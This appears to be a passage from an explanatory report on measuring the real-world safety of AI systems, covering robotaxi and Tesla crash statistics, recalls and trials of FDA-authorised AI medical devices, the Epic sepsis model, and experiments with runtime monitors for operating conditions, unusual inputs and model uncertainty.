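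The order leaves out most of the violations in the earlier case reports. Companies don't have to report a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without causing a crash, although NHTSA can investigate if it learns of the incident another way. Companies can also ask to keep three answers confidential: the software version, the description of what happened, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD).

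The published files are difficult to use even for counting crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that companies fill in the same field differently. When a car has no human driver, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered "remote". Selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Towing is also a poor measure of severity. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, even though the automated car is usually the one that gets hit. Fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. NHTSA adds that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse.

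The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which can affect the results. Jang used a language model to classify each crash from its description. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model's classification matched in only 7 of them. Jang attributes the mismatch to the way operators frame their accounts, and used the contact points instead to determine who hit whom.

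Researchers can compare the kinds of crashes that automated cars and humans have even when companies publish no mileage. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. But a small share doesn't imply a low rate per mile. If other drivers often ran into a company's cars, single-vehicle crashes could be a small share of its total even if its cars often hit lamp posts.

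### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed study behind its safety figures, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver. The study compares Waymo's crashes per mile, taken from federal files, with police-reported crashes per mile for human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same areas. The largest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes that injured anyone (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent, but there were so few that the interval ran from 39% to 99%.

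Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse. The table shows the main types of injury crash, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
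| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because 3 is such a small count, the true average could easily be as low as 1 or as high as 8. A standard calculation for small counts puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%.

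Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, partly because a robotaxi has much less control over the driver behind it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. In their data on two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The confidence interval for the second figure includes no difference.

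Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and about a quarter of those were not real crashes, were not on public roads or happened under manual control. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had covered about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

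The judgement about calling the police is subjective, but it can be partly checked against the federal records. The police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. The choice of human drivers for the comparison is a bigger source of uncertainty. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, whereas Waymo uses 6.71.

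Part of this fivefold gap comes from crashes that drivers don't report, which Waymo adjusts for by raising its human crash rate. Federal researchers estimate that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, which would make the full number about 1.5 times the police count (1/0.68). Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Waymo weights its human rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs. Busy city streets have more crashes per mile, so the IIHS comparison may well understate Waymo's advantage there.

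Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate even without the adjustment for unreported crashes. Removing the adjustment would lower the human rate for all five cities from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The two methods are subject to different errors, and both show a large reduction.

Waymo's injury figures are also lower partly because some of its cars are empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Jang measured the effect across companies in more serious crashes. Someone was injured in 66% of those involving human drivers and 28% of those involving driverless cars, a gap of 38 percentage points. Counting only driverless cars with someone inside reduced the gap to 22 points, so empty cars explained about 42% of it. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone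 is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that the cars have fewer violent crashes as well as fewer people to injure.

The human averages include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody has reliable mileage for sober, attentive drivers, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them. Its figures show what would happen if its cars replaced typical drivers on those streets, but not whether the cars drive as well as a careful person would, which was the point in dispute in Santa Monica.

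### How many miles without a death

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. A calculation called the *rule of three* gives the distance it would need to drive.

If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. A fleet that has driven n miles without a fatal crash therefore has, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below r at the same confidence level takes 3/r miles without a fatal crash.

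In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Showing that a driverless fleet does better would take three times that distance, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars had none in the study's 50 million miles, which shows only that their rate was below one per 17 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Average human drivers would have had a 33% chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash.

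A single death increases the distance needed to show a rate below the human one. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. A count of crash involvements includes this crash, even though the Waymo was stationary. With one event, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the distance needed rises to about 215 million miles.

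The rule also applies to violations. To show that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, a company needs 3,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That statement would be much more informative if Waymo also gave the number of buses its cars have met since then.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weak point. Strictly, the count should restart with every software update, but Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions, which is reasonable if each is at least as safe as the last. The release that made its cars drive past school buses did not meet that condition, and a fleet's average over several years can hide a defect that lasted two months.

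### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla Mag, a French site for Tesla owners, reports figures that Tesla posted in October 2026 for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver assistance system. In North America, cars using the system drove 9.48 billion miles in 12 months and had 1,579 major collisions, or one per 6.0 million miles. A major collision is one in which an airbag or other restraint deployed.

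| Who was driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 845,915 |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 660,164 |

Tesla's headline claim is the ninefold difference between the first row and the last. Tesla estimates the last row from federal statistics on mileage and crashes, while the other rows come from its own cars' data. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman examines an earlier edition of the report and concludes that its comparisons are unsound. One problem he raises is that the cars behind the US average are more than 12 years old. A newer car with automatic emergency braking would be expected to crash less, whoever was driving.

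Tesla's estimate of the US average, 1.5 major collisions per million miles, also looks high beside Waymo's figures. Waymo estimates that human drivers on city streets, excluding freeways, have 1.06 crashes per million miles in which their own airbag inflates. A national average that includes freeways ought to be lower. The definitions differ somewhat, since Tesla also counts other restraints, but using Waymo's figure as the average would reduce Tesla's advantage from about nine times to about six.

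Manually driven Teslas with active safety features are a better comparison, because the cars are similar and the same equipment records the crashes. In that comparison, the difference is threefold. Some of it may come from the roads on which drivers use the software. For example, if both groups had 0.2 major collisions per million miles on highways and 1.0 in cities, the software would make no difference on either type of road. But if 75% of the miles driven with the software were on highways, compared with 25% of the manual miles, the overall rates would be 0.4 and 0.8, and the software would appear to halve the risk.

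Comparing crashes on the same type of road avoids this problem. EVWire reports that Tesla's North American results for 2025 showed 44.7% fewer major collisions on highways, 68.8% on arterial roads, 49.6% on urban roads and 40.3% on local streets. If these figures are also relative to manually driven Teslas, the reduction on three of the four road types is closer to half than to the two-thirds that a threefold difference implies. The periods differ, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that road mix explains some of the gap and leaves a substantial part unexplained.

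Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. They may prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain or through a confusing junction, which would move difficult miles into the manual row of the table. Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash, while the federal order uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts it as manual, though crashes with that much warning are probably uncommon.

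The human supervisor matters more than any of these details. Tesla's figure covers the driver and the software together, so it leaves out every mistake the driver corrects in time. If drivers prevented 99 of every 100 major collisions the software would otherwise have had, the software alone would have one about every 60,000 miles. If they prevented half, it would have one about every 3 million miles. The collision count would be the same in both cases, so it can't show how the system would perform without a driver. For that, researchers would need to know how often drivers step in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

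For the same reason, Tesla's rate can't be compared directly with Waymo's. Tesla's figure is for supervised cars on every kind of road, while Waymo's is for driverless cars on city streets. Airbags in Waymo's own cars inflated in about 0.05 crashes per million miles, or one per 20 million, which is less than a third of Tesla's rate.

Tesla has also presented evidence to European regulators. Its *Article 39* reports that Tesla engineers drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collisions due to the system's performance. Even if there were no collisions of any kind, the rule of three shows only that the rate was below one per 264,000 miles. Tesla estimates that average American drivers have one major collision per 660,000 miles, so the test could not have shown that the system matched them. The billions of miles driven in North America are much stronger evidence, despite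 the problems with the comparison.

### Low crash rates and repeated violations

California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, when the company already had a record of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban does not contradict that record, which covers only surface streets because Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison. The record therefore excludes the incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes.

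Including those roads would have changed the figures little, because they count crashes and most violations don't end in one. Even if each of the 24 known entries into closed lanes or construction zones had a 1 in 50 chance of injuring someone, which would be an alarming risk for the people working there, the expected total would be about half an injury crash. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes on surface streets, so the increase would be too small to notice.

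A crash rate averaged over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car behaves in rare situations. A car that handled every intersection perfectly but drove into every closed lane would have an excellent crash rate if it rarely encountered closed lanes. A regulator responsible for road workers therefore has good reason to examine how the car behaves at closed lanes, although the crash rate is the better guide for someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi across town.

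Raw counts can mislead in the opposite direction. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. The cars were getting safer even as the total number of crashes rose.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. The best-known figures come from the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, which asks bus drivers to count illegal passings on a single day. In 2019, 130,963 drivers in 39 states counted 95,319 vehicles passing illegally, or about seven for every ten buses. At that rate, there would be more than 17 million illegal passings in a 180-day school year.

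Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally, but the survey can't be used to work out how likely a driver who meets one is to pass it, because nobody counted the drivers who stopped. The share who passed illegally would be about 1.5% if each bus met 50 vehicles a day while its lights were flashing, but under 0.4% if it met 200. Waymo's citations also leave out the encounters in which its cars stopped. A sound comparison requires a count of encounters as well as passings, which could come from using the cameras on school buses to record every vehicle that meets them.

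### Recalls and trials of medical devices

Without a count of uses, researchers who want to compare large numbers of AI devices usually have to count the devices themselves.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, or an average of three each. The most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

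The last figure suggests that many devices reach hospitals with faults that better testing would have found. Makers of most American devices of this kind get them authorised by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which often requires no test on patients. Lee and colleagues found that recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

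However, some of the 43% may reflect how new the devices are. A device that the FDA authorised in late 2023 was followed for only about a year, so any recall in the study had to be an early one. If every device had the same chance of a recall each year, 20% of the recalls among 100 devices followed for five years would come in the first year. Adding 100 devices followed for only one year would raise that share to 33%, although no device would be more likely to be recalled early. A fairer measure would be recalls per device in each year after authorisation.

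Recall counts are also a poor measure of how many patients were at risk, because one recall may cover a single hospital's software and another thousands of scanners. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or they may sell more of them and have more staff looking for faults. As with TruDi, a recall of a device that uses AI may also be unrelated to its learned model.

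In a review for PLOS Digital Health, Lunde (2026) searched a trial register and the medical literature for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The search linked only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results. Three devices, or 0.2%, had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

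The search may have missed some trials, for instance any registered before a company renamed its algorithm for sale. Outcome trials also matter more for some devices than others. Software that removes noise from a scan may be useful without any measurable effect on deaths, whereas a tool that decides which patients a doctor sees first could easily cause harm. But even if Lunde missed nine trials for every one found, only about 30 devices would have been tested on patient outcomes. For nearly all the rest, nobody can say whether patients do better or worse when a hospital uses them.

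### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model before any independent team had published a large evaluation of it. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model, built by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, repeatedly calculates each patient's risk from the data in the record and can alert staff when the score gets too high.

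Wong, Otles and colleagues provided one in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. They then checked which patients had reached a score of 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, before the sepsis began.

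The model reached that score for only 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709. It also reached that score in 6,128 stays without sepsis. Alerts would have gone off in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts would have been correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many of the correct alerts would have been of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients had both an alert and delayed antibiotics.

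Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. A different threshold would change the balance between misses and false alarms, but it would not make the model better at identifying patients with sepsis. Researchers measure this ability by how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its documents, and the Michigan team found 63%.

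Later studies of the original model had very different results. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull and colleagues, 2023) covered 11,512 inpatients and used a threshold of 5. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits.

| Study | Sepsis cases that the model flagged | Alerts that were right |
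|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, hospital stays | 33% | 12% |
| Cull and colleagues, hospital stays | 86% | 34% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues, emergency visits | 15% | 8% |

The lower threshold can't account for Cull and colleagues' better results, because their false alarm rate among patients without sepsis was about the same as Michigan's. They also found that the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after the hospital introduced the model. That is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from the effects of anything else the hospital changed at the time, including the extra attention staff paid to sepsis.

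Timing is a more likely explanation for at least some of the variation. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues tested the model on about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. When they used scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model was apparently detecting signs that the staff already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and drugs they had ordered. Counting late scores can therefore make the model look excellent even if it tells doctors almost nothing new.

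Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The first two changes address the problem that Kamran and colleagues measured. The original model's poor results don't apply to the new one.

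Local training should help with distribution shift, since the model learns from the patients it will assess. But two hospitals may then be running different models under the same name, so good results at one are weak evidence about the other. Each hospital has to measure its own model's performance, and a small one may struggle because it has few cases. If a hospital has 100 cases of sepsis in a year and the model flags 60 of them in time, the true sensitivity could be from about 50% to 70%.

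## Experiments on monitors that check inputs and operating conditions

A violation rate calculated over a million miles of driving or a year of sepsis cases comes too late to protect an individual pedestrian or patient. A runtime monitor, by contrast, has to raise its alarm while there is still time to act. Some monitors predict the violation itself, while simpler ones check only whether the system is still in the kind of situation it was built for.

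When a robotaxi drives into fog, an *ODD monitor* compares the measured visibility with the maker's declared minimum. An *OOD detector* compares the camera images with the model's training images. An *uncertainty monitor* checks for signs that the model may be wrong, such as disagreement among several versions of it. These checks can give different results. The fog may be within the declared limit but thicker than any fog in the training images, and the model may still detect every pedestrian.

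### Declared limits

An ODD monitor is usually a short list of rules. Engineers choose conditions that the system can measure, such as speed, rainfall and time of day, and set a permitted range for each. A program raises an alarm when any measurement leaves its range. Engineers can verify the rules line by line, but the rules are useless for conditions that no sensor or data feed measures. For example, Waymo could write "no closed freeway lanes" into its operating conditions, but its cars still had to recognise the cones marking a closure to follow that rule.

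Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, set limits of this kind for a model that inspects photographs of welds on Renault car axles. They tested the model on altered images, found the levels of brightness and blur at which its performance fell sharply, and made those levels the limits. LNE, a French testing laboratory, then tested the monitor on 11,000 images. It detected 90% to 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but only 68% to 79% of its alarms were correct. The laboratory checked whether each image was degraded, so its results don't measure how often the model would have misjudged the weld.

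### Learning the limits from simulations

Often nobody knows in advance which conditions a model can't handle. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre of the runway, so that a controller can steer it back. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, used simulations to find the conditions in which TaxiNet fails.

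They ran 500 simulations with different times of day, weather and starting positions. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. At each moment, they recorded the conditions and whether the aircraft mostly kept to this constraint over a short period soon afterwards. They ignored brief lapses, from which the aircraft would recover. They then trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to predict from the conditions whether the aircraft would stay on course. When the tree predicted that it would not, a backup controller standing in for a human pilot took over.

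The decision tree checked conditions such as the weather and the time, and Torfah and colleagues left out the camera images. A monitor that used the same images as TaxiNet might have failed whenever TaxiNet did.

The first monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors. It raised far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered a long stretch of the centreline. A second monitor, which also used data on skid marks, raised an alarm once the aircraft had been on them for ten time steps, and the backup steered the aircraft back to the centre.

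The first monitor could not have learned the skid-mark limit, because it had no data on skid marks. Torfah and colleagues illustrate both monitors with example runs but don't report how often either missed a problem or raised a false alarm. They trained the monitors to prefer false alarms to missed violations, but they warn that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

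In later work on simulated driving, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) improved a monitor by searching for cases it got wrong and learning from them. A bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), tried a variation of this method on a car approaching a parked one. It worked well in a simple scene but raised too many alarms as the scenes became more complex.

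### Learning the limits from recorded data

Simulations can include failures, but records of normal operation may contain none. The method that Christensen and colleagues propose for deriving an ODD needs only records of acceptable conditions, although it can also use examples of unacceptable ones. Each record has an influence on a new condition that shrinks with the distance d between them:

influence = e^(−d²/(2w²))

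where w is the width of the record's zone of influence. The method combines the influences by multiplying together what each one leaves over and subtracting the result from 1. If a new condition is one width from one record and two widths from another, the influences are 0.61 and 0.14, and the combined score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.66.

Engineers set the threshold using records they have held back. They decide what share of acceptable conditions they will accept excluding by mistake, say 10%, and choose the threshold that about 10% of the held-back records fall below. If future acceptable conditions resemble the recorded ones, the monitor will wrongly exclude about 10% of them.

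Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct limits they already knew. Over 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were within those limits. But it accepted only 59% of the permitted conditions for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres, and 46% for the horizontal part. The recorded data left out large parts of the permitted range, and many of the test conditions came from those parts. In ordinary flight, the share of permitted conditions that the method wrongly rejects should be much closer to 10%.

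A simpler method would draw the tightest boundary around all the records that has no dents or holes, but this can enclose conditions that nobody has recorded. On test points from a region that Christensen and colleagues had excluded, the simple boundary wrongly accepted 55%, compared with 4% for their method. When they also gave their method examples from the excluded region, its error rate on those points fell to about 0.6%.

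Even so, if a fleet has often driven too fast in rain without crashing, fast driving in rain will count as inside the ODD.

### A test in simulated traffic

In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a monitor of operating conditions to choose which controller drove a simulated car. Each car had 15 neural-network controllers, each trained in a different set of conditions. The monitor used the weather, time of day, type of road and distance to other road users to estimate how likely each controller was to violate a constraint, such as leaving the lane for too long. It chose the controller with the lowest estimated risk, or a slower fail-safe controller if that risk was still too high.

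When the test conditions matched the training conditions, averaging the controllers' outputs led to violations in more than half of the steering tests and almost 90% of the city traffic tests. The monitor did much better, especially when Luque-Cerpa and colleagues allowed more frequent use of the fail-safe. With up to 30% unnecessary switches, the car avoided violations in up to 80% of the steering tests and 70% of the city tests.

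The experiments also covered conditions for which none of the controllers had been trained. Even with the best controller chosen, the car violated its constraints in more than half of these tests when it had no fail-safe. Frequent use of the fail-safe helped here too. The controllers were deliberately narrow, so these rates are a poor guide to how a commercial robotaxi would perform. But the results show that a moderate gain in safety may require a lot of unnecessary caution from a monitor.

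### How an OOD detector scores an input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score can come from the network's outputs or from the distance between the input and the training data. This kind of monitor can detect hazards that a weather limit would miss, such as an armchair lying in the road on a sunny day.

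A network that classifies objects produces a number z for each category it knows. A standard formula, called softmax, turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

share of category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The simplest score is 1 minus the largest share. If the outputs are 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for lamp post, the pedestrian's share is 0.94 and the score is 0.06. If they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the largest share is 0.40 and the score is 0.60.

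This score takes almost no computation, but it can mislead because the shares must add up to 1 even if the object belongs to none of the categories. For example, the network may give a dog a 94% share for "pedestrian". Some detectors therefore use the outputs before the formula turns them into shares.

The second method measures distance. A detector describes each image by a few numbers, or *features*, and checks how far a new image's features are from those of the training images. It helps to account for features that normally vary together. Suppose x is an image's brightness and y is the sharpness of its edges, each measured in standard deviations from the training average, and r is the correlation between them. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance D, is then given by

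D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

If brighter training images usually have sharper edges, the correlation r between brightness and edge sharpness might be 0.9. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5. An equally bright image with edges 1.5 standard deviations less sharp than average has a distance of about 6.7. Neither feature is extreme alone, but bright images with soft edges are rare in this training set, and this one might well show fog.

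Detectors can also flag ordinary objects as unusual, which could make a car brake needlessly. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests detectors for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, on the STU benchmark of road scenes containing unexpected objects such as armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats. In the forest scenes shown, two older detectors wrongly labelled tree trunks as unusual, but the paper's new method did not.

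### Thresholds and measures

Engineers usually set a detector's threshold by running it on familiar inputs that they kept out of training. If 95% of those inputs score below the threshold, about 5% of familiar inputs will raise a false alarm in use. This method requires no dangerous examples, which are hard to collect, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous inputs the detector will catch.

Researchers report several measures of a detector's performance:

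- The *detection rate* is the share of the unusual or dangerous inputs that raise an alarm. Engineers often call it recall, which has nothing to do with recalling a product.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of the other inputs that raise an alarm. Papers often give it at the threshold where the detection rate is 95%.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct.
- The *AUROC*, on which the original Epic sepsis model scored 63% at Michigan, is here the chance that a random unusual input scores higher than a random familiar one.

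Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a monitor classifies correctly, can be high even when the monitor misses every violation. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) compared monitors that predict violations on 400 simulated drives, 69 of them unsafe. An older decision-tree method classified every drive as safe. It missed all 69 unsafe drives, but its accuracy was 83% because it was right about the other 331. The paper's own monitors caught 53 of the 69 on average, and their accuracy was 95%, only about 12 percentage points higher.

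### Monitors of the model's own uncertainty

An input can look ordinary and still be hard for a particular model. A monitor can check for this by comparing the answers of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. If five networks put a pedestrian at 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres, the estimate is probably sound, but if their answers range from 12 to 45 metres, the car should slow down. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. Another method, *Monte Carlo dropout*, needs less computing because it trains only one network. It runs that network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the answer changes.

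Networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. If none of the training images showed a person pushing a bicycle at night, all five networks may be wrong when they encounter one. One of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles is that a monitor should not fail for the same reason as the model it checks.

*Conformal prediction* gives a range of answers instead of a single one, such as "between 17 and 24 metres", and uses held-back data to set the width so that the range contains the true value, say, 95% of the time. A wide range is a warning that the prediction is uncertain. The guarantee holds only while new inputs resemble the held-back data, so it may fail in the unfamiliar conditions where it would be most useful.

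Other monitors check whether a model's answers are consistent over time. A real object rarely vanishes for a tenth of a second or turns from a vehicle into a bicycle. A check for sudden label changes could have raised an alarm in Tempe, where Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg in the seconds before its car hit her.

Some of these methods require access to the model's internals, which engineers may not have. In the interview study *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four practitioners said they could see the model only as a black box. Interviewees also found it unclear how a model's confidence related to its correctness, which made it hard to decide when a monitor should raise an alarm. They often relied instead on monitors that don't use machine learning.

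### Three monitors on one landing system

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three types of monitor on the same task, finding the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. They worked at French research institutes and the aerospace company Thales.

The available training set had 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth, but only 64% of them were within the operational design domain (ODD). The researchers discarded the rest and trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 images of 22 runways, keeping others for validation. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 different runways. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or detected one that wasn't there.

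The *ODD monitor* checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range for a normal landing, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the images came with no weather data, so the monitor couldn't check for it.

The *OOD monitor* measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the image is). It rejected an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.

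The *error monitor* checked the values in the network's last layer. Dario and colleagues recorded these values whenever the network detected a runway correctly in training, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. In use, the monitor rejected any detection whose values fell outside all the boxes. Many papers would call this an OOD detector, but Dario and colleagues use that term only for monitors that check just the input. Unusual values inside the network can come from an unusual input or from a mistake on an ordinary one. The paper also describes ensembles and dropout as ways to detect errors but does not test them.

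The table gives the results as percentages of all the test images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of each monitor's rejections that were correct.

| Monitors in use | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Right answers rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
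| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the three monitors caught nearly half of the wrong answers, but they rejected 41% of all the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the wrong answers. The network was wrong on 20.2% of all the images and on 17.7% of those that passed all three monitors. With the error monitor alone, it was wrong on 18.1% of the images that passed, and only 11% of the images were rejected.

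Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern. They acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system. They deliberately chose a simple OOD monitor to illustrate the idea, and a better one might do well.

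A second experiment damaged the test images with blur, fog, noise or changed brightness, each at three levels. The ODD monitor could not have detected these changes, because the aircraft's position stayed the same. The other two monitors gave very different results, again shown as percentages of all images.

| Damage to the images | Wrong answers | Caught by OOD monitor | Right answers it rejected | Caught by error monitor | Right answers it rejected |
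|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The OOD monitor caught every wrong answer on noisy images, but only because it rejected nearly all of those images. It missed most of the wrong answers on images with medium frosted blur, presumably because the blur left the four properties it checks within their usual ranges. The error monitor was the most precise of the three on undamaged images, but it missed 94% of the wrong answers under heavy noise. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting clearly abnormal images first and using the error monitor on the rest.

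### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

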